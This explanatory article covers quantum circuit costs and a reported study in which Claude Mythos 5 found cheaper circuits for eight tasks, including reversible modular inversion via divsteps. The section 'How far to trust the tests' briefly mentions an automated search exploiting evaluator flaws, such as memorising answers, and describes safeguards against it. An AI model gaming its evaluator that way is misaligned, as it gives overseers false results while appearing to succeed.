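# The mathematical identities Claude Mythos 5 used to shrink quantum circuits

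## What quantum circuit designers count and why temporary values are expensive

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard University and Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's large language models, had redesigned the circuits for eight common quantum computing tasks. For seven of them, the new circuits need both fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates, an especially resource-intensive operation, than the best earlier designs (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*). For the eighth, which involves inverting a number modulo a prime, the search produced a new way to make the calculation reversible.

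### Qubits, Toffoli gates and error correction

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1 in which each value has a weight. Three qubits can hold a combination of all eight strings from 000 to 111, and a gate acts on all eight at once. Weights can be negative, so two contributions to the same outcome may cancel. Quantum algorithms use this effect, called interference, to make wrong answers cancel and right ones add up.

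A quantum circuit is a fixed list of gates, and three kinds of gate are enough for ordinary arithmetic. NOT flips a bit. Controlled-NOT (CNOT) flips one bit if another is 1. The Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, so it turns (a, b, t) into (a, b, t ⊕ ab). Here ab means "a AND b", and ⊕ is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. If t starts at 0, it ends as ab. IBM's online course lesson *Classical computations on quantum computers* shows how to translate any circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs into these three gates, one piece at a time.

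Error correction makes Toffoli gates resource-intensive. Qubits are fragile, so engineers plan to build each *logical qubit* out of many physical ones that together catch and correct errors. The surface code, a leading scheme for this, needs fairly few resources for the Clifford gates, a family that includes CNOT. The Toffoli gate is outside that family, and so is the T gate, a small rotation from which designers can build a Toffoli. Each T gate uses up a specially prepared qubit called a magic state, and clean magic states are hard to make. *A Platform-aware Compilation Framework for Fault-tolerant Quantum Computation* (2026) describes a widely studied recipe that turns 15 noisy magic states into a single good one. Surface-code machines therefore use nearly all their resources on gates outside the Clifford family, according to *The resource cost of magic in a code block* (2026).

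The same paper points to cultivation, a newer way of making magic states that takes far fewer resources. The Toffoli count only approximates the resources a circuit needs, and it may become a worse approximation if magic states keep getting easier to make. It is still the usual measure, and designers who use it mostly treat the resources needed for CNOTs as negligible.

The other number designers watch is the qubit count, the largest number of logical qubits in use at once. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) notes that today's machines have only hundreds to thousands of physical qubits. Each logical qubit requires many physical ones.

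### No choosing and no erasing

Gu and colleagues name two constraints that ordinary programs do not face.

A quantum circuit cannot choose a path. Suppose a program runs a cheap routine of 50 gates when some flag is 0 and a long routine of 1,000 gates when the flag is 1. An ordinary computer checks the flag and runs one of them. On a quantum computer the flag may be in a superposition of 0 and 1, and measuring it would destroy the superposition. So the designer has to put both routines into the circuit and attach the flag as an extra control, so that each routine takes effect only where it should. Every run then costs at least 1,050 gates, even if the flag is almost never 1. An algorithm that is fast on a laptop because it takes shortcuts on most inputs can lose that whole advantage here. (If the task tolerates a few wrong answers, the designer can sometimes leave the rare case out.)

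The second constraint is reversibility. The input must always be recoverable from the output, so the circuit can't erase anything. An ordinary program can replace a with ab, but a quantum circuit can't, because when b is 0 the result is 0 whatever a was. The circuit has to write ab into a fresh qubit instead. Long calculations produce many of these temporary values, and each occupies a qubit.

Temporary values left in spare qubits spoil interference. For example, a Hadamard gate turns a qubit set to 0 into an equal combination of 0 and 1. A second Hadamard turns it back into 0, because the two contributions to 1 have opposite signs and cancel. If a CNOT between the two Hadamards copies the qubit's value onto a spare qubit, and the copy stays there, one contribution to 1 comes with a spare bit of 0 and the other with a spare bit of 1. These are different outcomes, so they no longer cancel,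 and measuring the first qubit gives 0 or 1 at random. Undoing the copy before the second Hadamard restores the reliable 0.

So temporary qubits have to return to zero. The standard method, called *uncomputation*, is to reverse the operations that filled them.

### A worked example: the AND of three bits

Suppose a circuit has to compute abc, which is 1 only if all three inputs are 1. It needs one temporary qubit t and one result qubit r, both starting at 0.

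| Step | What happens | Toffolis so far | Qubits in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The inputs a, b and c are in place | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | A Toffoli on a and b writes ab into t | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | A Toffoli on t and c writes abc into r | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | A repeat of step 1 turns t into ab ⊕ ab = 0 | 3 | 4 |

The circuit costs three Toffolis and five qubits. The answer was ready after two Toffolis, and the third only cleans up.

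The same approach works for any calculation. The circuit runs it forward, copies the answer out with CNOTs, then runs the calculation backward. This roughly doubles the number of gates, and every temporary value has to stay in its qubit until the backward run reaches it.

### Storing a value or computing it again

A designer who is short of qubits can clear temporary values early and recompute them later. For example, a circuit might compute the AND of 101 bits one bit at a time, with v₁ = x₁x₂, v₂ = v₁x₃, and so on up to v₁₀₀, which is the answer. Computing each value takes one Toffoli gate and one new qubit.

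One option is to keep every intermediate value until the end. This takes 100 Toffolis to compute forward and 99 to uncompute, for a total of 199, and it needs 100 qubits beyond the 101 that hold the inputs.

The other option is to keep only every tenth value. The circuit computes v₁ to v₁₀ and then undoes v₉ to v₁, which takes 19 Toffolis and leaves one qubit occupied. Ten such blocks take 190 Toffolis and leave v₁₀, v₂₀ and so on up to the answer, v₁₀₀. The circuit then clears the other nine stored values, starting from v₉₀, by running each one's block again for another 19 Toffolis. The total is 361 Toffolis, but the circuit never needs more than 19 extra qubits.

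*Multi-qubit Toffoli with exponentially fewer T gates* (2025) gives far more efficient ways to AND 101 bits, but the pattern here applies to any long chain of steps. The trade is common enough that there is software for it. *Reqomp* (2024) presents a tool from ETH Zurich that calculates when to clear temporary values and when to recompute them within given limits on qubits and gates.

### Clearing a bit by measuring it

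*Halving the cost of quantum addition* (Gidney, 2017) showed that storing the AND of two bits in a temporary bit takes four T gates and erasing it takes none. Addition produces many such temporary bits, so this method reduced the number of T gates needed to add two n-bit numbers from about 8n to about 4n. Gidney credits an equivalent construction to an earlier paper by Jones and adds that it applies much more widely than people had realized.

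In the example above, the qubit t holds ab. To clear it without a third Toffoli, the circuit applies a Hadamard to t and measures it. The result is 0 or 1 with equal chance whatever t held, so the measurement reveals nothing about a and b and does not collapse their superposition. If the result is 1, however, the sign flips on every part of the superposition in which t was 1, which are the parts where a and b are both 1. A controlled-Z gate on a and b flips those signs back. Controlled-Z is a Clifford gate, so it uses few resources. Designers call this procedure *measurement-based uncomputation*, and it reduces the three-bit AND from three Toffolis to two.

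This method adds a delay, because the machine has to wait for the measurement result before it knows whether to apply the correction. *The FLuid Allocation of Surface code Qubits (FLASQ) cost model* (2025) includes that delay in its accounting. More importantly, the correction avoids T gates only if the two bits that went into the AND are still available. Suppose r holds abc and the circuit clears it after t is gone. The sign error now affects the parts of the state where a, b and c are all 1, and correcting it takes a gate that needs as many T gates as a Toffoli. *The phase/state duality in reversible circuit design* (2021) notes more generally that after measuring away a temporary value f(x), the sign correction may itself need T gates, although the total can still be lower than before.

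If the circuit for the 101-bit chain keeps every value, the backward run needs no Toffolis, and the total falls from 199 to 100. If it keeps only every tenth value, the forward blocks also use 100 Toffolis in total. But to correct the sign after measuring v₉₀, the circuit needs v₈₉, which it cleared earlier, and rebuilding v₈₉ takes nine Toffolis. With nine stored values to clear, the total can reach 181.

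### Table lookup

Looking a value up sometimes takes fewer resources than calculating it. Quantum read-only memory, or QROM, loads entries from a fixed table into qubits. If the address is in a superposition, the output is the matching superposition of entries. The designer builds the table into the gates, so there is no separate memory device. For each entry, the circuit tests whether the address matches and, if it does, flips the output bits where the entry has a 1. The circuit can't branch on the address, so it goes through every entry on every run. In the standard design, the tests need Toffolis and the flips need only CNOTs. A longer table therefore needs more Toffolis, while wider entries need more qubits but no extra gates apart from CNOTs.

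Clearing the output by running the lookup backward would take as much work as the lookup itself. *Verifying Measurement Based Uncomputation* (Gidney, 2019) describes a method that takes less. Say a table has four entries, 101, 011, 110 and 001, at addresses 0 to 3. The circuit measures the three output qubits as before, and the first and third give 1. The sign is now wrong wherever the entry has an odd number of 1s in those two positions. Entry 101 has two, so address 0 is fine. The other three entries have one each, so addresses 1, 2 and 3 need their signs flipped. A second lookup makes this repair. However wide the entries are, it needs only one bit per address, indicating whether to flip the sign, so a smaller circuit can do it.

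### The cost product

Most of these choices lower one count and raise the other, so anyone searching for good circuits needs a single score. Gu and colleagues multiplied the Toffoli count by the qubit count, as 林 (2026) reports in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*. If the Toffolis run one after another, their number is roughly proportional to the running time, so the product measures space multiplied by time.

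The ranking it gives can differ from the ranking by either count. Here are three invented circuits for the same task:

| Circuit | Toffolis | Qubits | Cost product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 400 | 400,000 |
| B | 3,000 | 100 | 300,000 |
| C | 1,400 | 200 | 280,000 |

A has the fewest Toffolis and B has the fewest qubits, but C has the best score. B also scores better than A, although it needs three times as many gates. For the 101-bit AND with measurement-based clearing, storing every value gives a score of 100 Toffolis × 201 qubits = 20,100. Storing every tenth value gives a score of up to 181 × 120 = 21,720, so by this measure the saved qubits don't quite make up for the extra Toffolis.

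The product is a somewhat arbitrary choice. It treats halving the gates and halving the qubits as equally good, but a lab whose machine has 150 logical qubits could run only circuit B. According to the paper, the right score depends on the hardware and the application. The counts cover only logical resources, and the number of physical qubits depends on the error correction used.

### Identities and restructurings

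Designers can reduce the resources a circuit needs in two different ways. One is to use an *identity*, which is a pair of expressions that are always equal, and compute the one that needs fewer resources.

A controlled swap, for example, exchanges two bits, p and q, if a control bit c is 1. Written out directly, the new p is cq ⊕ (1 ⊕ c)p and the new q is cp ⊕ (1 ⊕ c)q, which takes four ANDs. But the new p also equals p ⊕ c(p ⊕ q), and the new q equals q ⊕ c(p ⊕ q). If c is 0, nothing changes. If c is 1, the first expression becomes p ⊕ p ⊕ q, which is q, and the second becomes p in the same way. Both expressions use the same AND, c(p ⊕ q), so the swap needs only one. *Efficient Block Encoding of Structured Hamiltonians by Separating Where and What* (2026) builds its controlled swaps this way, with four T gates each.

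The other way is *restructuring*, which means using a different algorithm for the same task or doing the work in a different order. For example, storing every tenth value in the 101-bit chain uses no new algebra and computes the same ANDs as before, but it changes when they happen and how long each result stays in memory. The new circuit for modular inversion is a larger example, built around divsteps, an existing algorithm that had been impractical to run reversibly. The two ways sometimes overlap, because an identity can make a new order of work possible.

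Identities suit automation well. A program can apply known rewrites to a circuit repeatedly, and the result will be correct because every rewrite preserves what the circuit computes. Gu and colleagues write that automated optimizers typically work this way, which keeps them close to the original design. Several recent large savings came from people who changed the algorithm, the way the data is stored and the reversible implementation together. A program that tries such changes loses the guarantee of correctness, and testing a general quantum circuit directly can require a simulation that takes an exponential amount of computation.

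## How Claude searched for circuits and what it achieved on the eight tasks

Gu and colleagues relied on testing rather than the guarantee that comes with safe rewrites. Claude could propose any design for a task, and a separate program, the evaluator, checked whether the circuit worked and counted its Toffolis and qubits.

### The search loop

Each search began with a written description of the task. Claude wrote a Python program that builds a circuit, and the evaluator tested it and returned a score and any errors. Claude then revised the design. According to 林, the search followed several approaches at once and kept the useful candidates for later rounds.

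Gu and colleagues call this an evolutionary framework. A traditional evolutionary search makes random changes to a population of candidates and keeps the ones that score best, but random changes nearly always break a working circuit. A language model can instead replace a whole subroutine and then adjust the rest of the code to fit. Sharma and Lau (2026) followed the same process with Claude in *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*, and relate it to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. IBM Research has used OpenEvolve, a software library for this kind of search, to look for new error-correcting codes.

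The basic loop doesn't always work well on quantum software. *Toward Quantum Software Automation* (2026) describes a trial of OpenEvolve on programs that reduce the effect of hardware errors. In 100 rounds, OpenEvolve found three improvements, the best of which cut running time by 19.9%. Checking each candidate required resource-intensive quantum simulation or execution, and the model received little feedback on each attempt beyond its score. Gu and colleagues avoided the first problem by choosing tasks that an ordinary computer can check with little computation. They eased the second by returning errors as well as scores.

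Following several approaches at once helps because a new algorithm often starts out worse than a polished version of an old one. Suppose a conventional design has a cost product of 300,000, and Claude tries a different algorithm whose first version scores 350,000. A search that kept only the best candidate would discard the new one, even if a few more rounds could have brought it down to 200,000.

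*53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude, while working on a decoder, ran 403 million simulations to find out how much memory the calculation needs in practice. The search on elliptic-curve point addition, the task that contains modular inversion, took about 53 hours.

### How the evaluator tests a circuit

One of the new circuits for point addition uses 935 qubits. Simulating it in full would require storing a weight for each of 2⁹³⁵ bit strings, and 2⁹³⁵ has 282 digits. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit for checking a general circuit at roughly 40 qubits.

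The evaluator avoids this limit because the circuits it tests use only certain operations. Khattar and colleagues at Google Quantum AI describe a family they call *kickmix* circuits, which contain reversible logic gates such as the Toffoli, gates such as controlled-Z that change only the sign or phase, and measurement-based uncomputation. If a kickmix circuit starts with a single string of bits, it holds a single string of bits after every instruction, so a simulator needs to store only one bit per qubit, plus the phase. The evaluator that Gu and colleagues published works similarly, and 林 describes it as tracking a set of bits and a sign.

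Measurement-based uncomputation is compatible with this rule even though its Hadamard gate creates a superposition, because the circuit measures the qubit immediately afterward. The simulator can choose 0 or 1 with equal probability as the measurement result, then flip the state's sign if the result is 1 and the qubit held 1 before the Hadamard gate.

The three-bit AND from the previous section shows how this works. The circuit has to write abc into r, using t as a temporary qubit. Suppose the evaluator picks the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, and the coin comes up 1.

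| Step | t | r | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | + |
| A Toffoli on a and b writes ab into t | 1 | 0 | + |
| A Toffoli on t and c writes abc into r | 1 | 0 | + |
| The circuit measures t and resets it to 0 | 0 | 0 | − |
| A controlled-Z on a and b corrects the sign | 0 | 0 | + |

This circuit then passes the evaluator's three checks: the output r is correctly 0, the sign is right, and every temporary qubit is back at zero.

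If the designer forgets the controlled-Z, the output is still correct and t is still clear, but the sign is wrong whenever a and b are both 1 and the coin gives 1, which happens in one random test out of eight. The chance that 100 random tests would all miss the mistake is less than two in a million. If the designer instead forgets to clear t, it ends at 1 in a quarter of the tests. Checking only the output would miss both faults, although either could ruin the interference that a quantum algorithm depends on.

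Tests on ordinary bits can also check how a circuit handles superpositions, because a gate acts on each string in a superposition separately. If a circuit handles every string correctly, including its sign, it also handles any combination of them correctly.

Khattar and colleagues prove that if a circuit fails on a share ε of inputs, its final state is within a distance of 2√ε of the correct one, where 0 means identical and 1 means perfectly distinguishable. A failure rate of one in 10,000 gives a distance of at most 0.02. The bound assumes that the tester draws inputs with the same frequencies as they have in the algorithm's superposition, so a circuit that works on uniformly random inputs could still do badly in an algorithm that mostly uses unusual ones.

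These tests are fast enough for a search that has to try many designs. On a single processor core, Google's simulator ran 102,400 tests of an 86-million-gate decoder circuit in 150 seconds.

### How far to trust the tests

An automated search can exploit flaws in its evaluator as well as find good circuits. If the test inputs never changed, for example, a program could pass by storing the right answers. To prevent this, Google's version chooses the test inputs using a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the submitted circuit file, so changing one byte of the file produces a new set of tests. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026) describes another precaution, which was to validate the evaluators and then freeze them before any AI-written solution came in.

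The evaluator is independent of Claude but not of Gu and colleagues, who wrote its rules for passing or failing a circuit. They have published the code, so others can rerun the tests and look for gaps.

Sampling also can't show that a circuit works on every input when there are too many inputs to try, but a mathematical proof can. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Kohli (2026) describes a search in which AI agents prove their programs correct in Lean, a proof-checking language. Sharma and Lau used tests during their search and afterward proved that one of the resulting circuits carries out its integer calculation correctly for every input and every set of measurement results.

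### What a rewriting optimizer would miss

Optimizers that apply only safe rewrites don't need such tests, but Khattar and colleagues write that these optimizers help only on small pieces of a circuit.

The earlier decoder circuit used a version of Euclid's algorithm, in which the sequence of steps depends on the data. Claude switched to the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which repeats similar steps a fixed number of times and so suits a circuit whose sequence of steps can't change with the data. An optimizer making small rewrites would probably have kept Euclid's algorithm and only tidied the circuit.

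A rewriting optimizer also can't remove circuitry that matters only for rare inputs, since the smaller circuit would compute a slightly different function. The evaluator can accept the smaller circuit if the task allows a few failures.

### What people did

Anthropic describes Claude as "working largely on its own." The researchers chose the eight tasks, wrote the descriptions, and decided how to score the results and how many failures to allow. They sometimes asked Claude during a search to consider a wider range of designs, but according to Antipov, they did not step in during ordinary rounds.

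The requests to look more widely suggest that Claude's search sometimes covered a narrower range of ideas than the researchers wanted. Such requests contain no technical suggestion, but they could still make a large difference. The decoder improved so much because Claude changed the algorithm, which it might never have tried if it had kept refining Euclid's algorithm.

Choosing the tasks and the score was also a substantial part of the research, although it didn't produce any circuits. Someone had to identify a calculation that uses most of the resources in a useful algorithm, separate it from the parts that ordinary computers can't check, and state exactly what counts as a correct result.

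Sharma and Lau report that in their own project they supplied the tasks and controls, Claude proposed and implemented designs, and conventional software fitted the numerical constants and evaluated the programs. They add that the final circuits build partly on earlier work, including published methods for addition and table lookup.

### Results on the eight tasks

The tasks come from numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, quantum simulation and number theory. The table compares the new circuits with earlier ones.

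| Task | Compared with | Toffoli count | Qubit count | Cost product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed–Solomon decoder, for optimization | A circuit based on Euclid's algorithm | About 12 times lower in the most expensive part | Lower | Lower |
| Modular inversion, within elliptic-curve point addition | The earlier circuit with the fewest qubits | 17 times lower | 12% higher | About 15 times lower |
| Six other tasks, including ones in chemistry, quantum simulation and numerical computation | The best earlier circuits | Lower | Lower | Lower |

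The 12-fold reduction for the decoder applies only to the part that used the most Toffoli gates, so the reduction for the whole circuit is probably smaller. For instance, if that part had accounted for 90% of the Toffoli gates, cutting it 12-fold would reduce the total by a factor of a little under 6.

The 17-fold and 12% figures for inversion describe one version of the new design, and the figure in the last column is 17 divided by 1.12, or about 15. These figures also depend on which circuit the new design is compared with. The most compact circuits tend to need extra gates, so a comparison with one of them makes the saving in gates look especially large. For point addition on a 256-bit curve, the 935-qubit circuit uses 4,006,673 Toffolis, so the product of qubits and Toffolis is about 3.7 billion. The task's documentation lists other designs with fewer Toffolis but more qubits, and some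 with fewer qubits but more Toffolis, so it doesn't give a single baseline or factor of improvement, as 林 points out.

Both large savings come mainly from restructuring. The decoder uses a different algorithm, and the inversion circuit reconstructs its past steps from the numbers it still holds instead of storing a full record of them. Claude needed new algebraic relations to make that reconstruction possible.

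### Seven tasks or eight?

Anthropic's summary of the work mentions eight circuits and says that Claude "found designs that improve on the best published circuits," without noting any exceptions. A reader could easily conclude that Claude reduced both counts in all eight.

According to the paper, both counts fell in seven of the eight tasks. The exception is modular inversion, where the new design offers a better trade-off but doesn't beat every earlier circuit on both counts. In that respect it resembles circuit C in the previous section's example. It is fair to call that an improvement, but of a different kind from the other seven.

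In seven of the tasks, Claude's circuits use fewer Toffolis and fewer qubits, so they are better under any score that rewards lower counts, including the researchers' choice, the product of the two counts. Whether the inversion circuit is better depends on how much a designer values each resource.

### Do the savings carry over to other versions of a task?

Each search produces a circuit for one exact specification, and a small change to the specification can remove the advantage. Sharma and Lau tested this with an autocallable, a financial contract that can pay out early depending on the prices of three assets. Claude's search led to a circuit with a cost product 2.39 times lower than that of a reference circuit they had built. The new circuit keeps three exact running sums and works out the returns only when it needs them, whereas the reference circuit keeps a rounded running return for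 each asset.

To do this, the circuit multiplies the sums by whole numbers fitted to the contract's settings. With the original correlation of 0.5 between the assets, one of the required ratios is √3, which the circuit approximates as 7,150/4,128. When Sharma and Lau changed the correlation to 0.35 and adjusted the volatilities, the circuit adapted to the new settings lost its advantage over the reference. A new search then found another design, with a cost product 1.35 times lower than the reference's.

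## Modular inversion: recovering past steps instead of storing them

Two numbers are inverses modulo a prime p if their product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For example, 3 and 5 are inverses modulo 7, because 3 × 5 = 15 = 2 × 7 + 1. Adding two points on an elliptic curve involves a division modulo p, and dividing by x means multiplying by the inverse of x. The primes commonly used in cryptography have about 256 bits, so finding an inverse by trial and error would take far too long.

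The textbook method is Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides one number by another and keeps the remainder. *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2020) explains that a quantum circuit can't follow it directly because the number of divisions, and the circuit for each one, depend on the input. Earlier designers often used Kaliski's algorithm instead, which needs only halving, comparing, adding and subtracting. According to *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), a circuit based on it runs 2n rounds for an n-bit modulus (512 rounds for 256 bits) because that is the most any input can need.

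Each round of Kaliski's algorithm is one of four kinds, depending on the current numbers. Two bits identify the kind, and *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* uses them to control a swap so that the same arithmetic can serve all four. Each round also has to determine which of two long numbers is larger, which takes about 256 Toffolis for 256-bit numbers.

The divsteps method avoids the long comparisons. Daniel J. Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published it in 2019 for ordinary computers, where cryptographic software can leak a secret if its running time depends on that secret. The method repeats one simple step a fixed number of times, whatever the input. A fixed number of steps would also suit a quantum circuit, but a divstep is hard to undo.

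### The three branches of a divstep

A divstep acts on three integers, δ, f and g, where f is always odd. It takes one of three branches, informally called *halve*, *add* and *swap* here.

| Branch | When it applies | New δ | New f | New g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve | g is even | 1 + δ | f | g/2 |
| Add | g is odd and δ is 0 or less | 1 + δ | f | (g + f)/2 |
| Swap | g is odd and δ is more than 0 | 1 − δ | g | (g − f)/2 |

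The standard definition combines halve and add into one formula for the new g, (g + (g mod 2)·f)/2. Here g mod 2 is 0 if g is even and 1 if g is odd.

To invert x modulo p, the calculation starts with δ = 1, f = p and g = x. The divisions by 2 always give whole numbers, because f is odd and the sum or difference of two odd numbers is even. The greatest common divisor of f and g is 1 at the start, because p is prime and x is not a multiple of p, and no step changes it. After enough steps g reaches 0, and f is then 1 or −1.

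The counter δ replaces a comparison of f and g. Each halving tends to shorten g and adds 1 to δ, so a positive δ suggests that g has become shorter than f. A swap then puts the shorter number in f's place. The branch depends only on the lowest bit of g and the sign of the small counter δ.

### The inverse of 3 modulo 7

To find the inverse, the calculation must reduce g to 0 and also track two coefficients, u and v, which connect f and g to the input x. After k steps, 2ᵏf ≡ ux and 2ᵏg ≡ vx (mod p). The coefficients start at u = 0 and v = 1. A halve step doubles u. An add step doubles u and adds the old u to v. A swap replaces u with 2v and v with v − u, using the old values of both.

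Here is the whole calculation for x = 3 and p = 7.

| Step | Branch | δ | f | g | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Swap | 0 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Halve | 1 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | Swap | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 | Halve | 1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | −3 |
| 5 | Swap | 0 | −1 | 0 | −6 | −7 |
| 6 | Halve | 1 | −1 | 0 | −12 | −7 |

After six steps, f = −1 and u = −12, so −64 and −12 × 3 leave the same remainder modulo 7. Changing both signs shows that 64 and 12 × 3 also leave the same remainder. That remainder is 1, because 64 = 9 × 7 + 1, so 12 is an inverse of 3 modulo 7. Subtracting 7 gives 5, the expected answer.

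Here 64 conveniently leaves a remainder of 1, but in general the result contains an unwanted factor of 2ᵏ. Because k is the same for every input, the designer can work out the correction in advance. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* describes a similar approach for Kaliski's algorithm, in which the fixed factor becomes part of how the circuit represents numbers.

For this input, g had already reached 0 after five steps. The circuit runs a sixth because the inputs 5 and 6 need six steps, and it has to run the same number for every input. The extra step raises δ and doubles u, but this does no harm because the fixed correction accounts for the doubling. Some circuits for Kaliski's algorithm need additional controls so that the extra rounds don't change the numbers.

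### Working backward from a state

Reversing a step means finding the old values from the new ones. Suppose a step has just produced the values δ, f and g. If it was a halve step, the old g was 2g and the old f was f. If it was an add step, the old g was 2g − f and the old f was again f. If it was a swap, the old g was f and the old f was f − 2g.

The new δ rules out some of these. A swap starts from a positive δ and always produces 0 or less. An add step starts from 0 or less and produces at most 1. A halve step can produce any value.

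| New δ | Possible last branches | Share of steps | Average information needed to identify the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Halve | 1/4 | 0 bits |
| 1 | Halve, add | 1/4 | 1 bit |
| 0 or less | Halve, add, swap | 1/2 | 1.5 bits |

The last two columns assume a long calculation in which g is odd half the time, as it roughly is for random inputs. In the bottom row, a swap then accounts for half the cases and the other two branches for a quarter each, so the average is 1.5 bits. The average over all steps is exactly one bit.

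The circuit can keep a simple record of that length by storing one bit per step for whether g was even or odd. Since δ always starts at 1, these bits determine every later δ and therefore every branch. But when the circuit undoes the steps one at a time, an odd g could mean either an add step or a swap. The circuit can distinguish the two by replaying δ from the start or by storing some extra bits.

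For a 256-bit prime, the circuit that 林 describes runs 533 steps, so a full list would occupy 533 qubits, more than half of the 935 that one version of the new point-addition circuit uses in total. A designer could clear and rebuild parts of the list, as in the 101-bit AND chain, but rebuilding them means repeating long arithmetic operations.

### The record contains information the circuit already has

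A 256-bit input has at most 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so there are at most 2²⁵⁶ different histories. In principle, 256 bits are enough to tell them apart, so more than half of a 533-bit list is redundant.

The later bits are redundant because the early ones identify the input. With p = 7, if 1 marks a step where g is odd and 0 a step where g is even, the inputs 1 to 6 produce the patterns 111, 011, 101, 001, 110 and 010 in the first three steps. All six are different, so three bits identify the input and determine every later bit. For larger primes too, the first n parities determine the lowest n bits of the input, given a fixed starting f and δ. The first 256 entries in the 533-bit list are in effect an encoded copy of x, and the other 277 add no information.

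The input x and its inverse also determine each other, so a circuit that holds the inverse has enough information to reconstruct the whole history. However, doing so takes many gates. Inverting the inverse would recover x, but that requires another modular inversion, with its own history to clear. Partway through, after k steps, 2ᵏf and ux leave the same remainder modulo p. This is enough to find x, but solving for x means dividing by u, which also requires a modular inversion.

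A useful recovery method therefore has to find the last branch directly from the current numbers, with much less work than a fresh inversion.

The values of δ, f and g aren't enough to determine the previous step. With p = 7, the inputs 1 and 3 both reach δ = 1, f = −1 and g = −1 after four steps, but input 3 gets there by a halve step from g = −2, and input 1 by an add step from g = −1. A circuit that held only these three numbers could not recover which step it had taken, whatever formula it used.

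The coefficients do differ, with u = 4 and v = −3 for input 3, and u = 12 and v = 5 for input 1. The circuit already needs coefficients to produce the inverse, so they are a natural place to look for the missing information.

### How a number can reveal an earlier branch

Antipov reports that Claude derived new algebraic relations and used them to get a formula for recovering past steps. Neither Antipov nor 林 gives the formula. Some elementary properties of divsteps, which are not Claude's result, make the basic idea easier to see.

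One of these properties is an identity that holds after every step:

fv − gu = p

In the table for 3 modulo 7, step 3 gives (−1)(−3) − (−2)(2) = 3 + 4 = 7. Step 4 gives (−1)(−3) − (−1)(4), which is also 7. Each branch preserves the identity. In a halve step, g becomes half as large and u twice as large, so their product stays the same. In an add step, fv and gu both grow by fu. In a swap, the new expression is g(v − u) − (g − f)v, which simplifies to fv − gu.

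The identity shows that the four numbers contain overlapping information. At the end of the calculation, f is 1 or −1 and g is 0, so v must be p or −p, with the same sign as f. A circuit can therefore use f to reset v, without any record of how v was computed.

A second property identifies swaps, which are the only steps after which u is not divisible by 4. The coefficient v is always odd, because it starts at 1 and changes only by adding or subtracting u, which is always even. A swap makes the new u twice an odd number, while a halve or add step makes it twice an even number. In the table, u is 2, 2 and −6 after the three swaps, and 4, 4 and −12 after the other steps.

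To see why this helps, consider how a circuit might run one step.

1. A CNOT copies the lowest bit of g into a spare qubit, the *odd flag*.
2. A Toffoli combines the odd flag with a bit showing whether δ is positive, and writes the result into another spare qubit, the *swap flag*.
3. If the swap flag is 1, the circuit exchanges f with g and u with v.
4. If the odd flag is 1, it carries out the necessary addition or subtraction.
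5. It halves g, doubles the new u and updates δ.

The numbers are now correct, but the two flags still depend on the input. If the circuit keeps them, they become part of the record. To clear a flag without undoing the step, the circuit must recompute the same bit from the new numbers and combine it with the flag, which resets the flag to 0.

The swap flag equals the second-lowest bit of u, so one CNOT clears it without a Toffoli. The odd flag must be 1 after a swap and 0 if the new δ is 2 or more. In the remaining cases, the last step could have been either halve or add, and the circuit needs another way to distinguish them. If g is odd half the time, these cases make up about half of all steps.

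Even the easy part, the test for swaps, works only if the circuit keeps u as an exact whole number. Many circuits reduce such coefficients modulo p to keep them short, but p is odd, so adding or subtracting multiples of it changes the remainder after division by 4. An exact u also keeps doubling after g reaches 0, so it needs extra space.

### A rule that works only for small numbers

Claude's first recovery rules worked only on small examples, Antipov reports. An invented rule shows how easily that can happen.

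Suppose a circuit has ruled out a swap, so the last step was either halve or add. The old v was the same as the new v if the step was halve, and v − u/2 if it was add. The numbers tend to grow during the calculation, so a plausible rule is to choose the step that gives the old v closer to 0, or halve if there is a tie.

With p = 7, the question comes up 14 times across the six inputs, counting every step until g reaches 0, and the rule gives the right answer every time. For instance, after four steps with input 1, u = 12 and v = 5. The old v was either 5 or −1, and the rule correctly gives −1, which corresponds to an add step.

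The rule fails when p = 11 and the input is 3. After six steps, δ = 1, u = 8 and v = −3. If the last step was a halve step, the old v was −3. If it was an add step, the old v was −7. The rule chooses −3, but the correct value is −7 because the last step was an add step. The rule makes no errors when p = 7, so a designer who tested only that case would have missed the failure.

Testing more primes would quickly expose this mistake, but a rule that failed only on a rare combination of large numbers would be harder to catch.

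According to Antipov, Claude moved from these early rules to mathematical analysis. It derived the new relations, obtained the recovery formula, tested it numerically, and then wrote a formal proof in Lean. This account draws on a description by Anthropic, which developed Claude and ran the experiment. The proof and the circuit are public, so others can check the result more easily than the story of how Claude found it.

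### Recovering some branches and recording others

The finished circuit recovers only the branches that take relatively few gates to work out and records the more difficult ones, according to the repository documentation that 林 describes. Changing which branches are recorded produces different combinations of qubits and gates. In this sense, Gu and colleagues have a new architecture for inversion rather than one circuit with a single pair of qubit and gate counts.

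In the version of the point-addition circuit with 935 qubits and about 4 million Toffolis, removing one qubit lowers the product of the two counts if it adds fewer than about 4,300 Toffolis (4 million divided by 934). Recovering a bit instead of storing it is therefore worthwhile if it takes one or two 256-Toffoli comparisons, but if recovery takes 10,000 Toffolis, it is better to store the bit.

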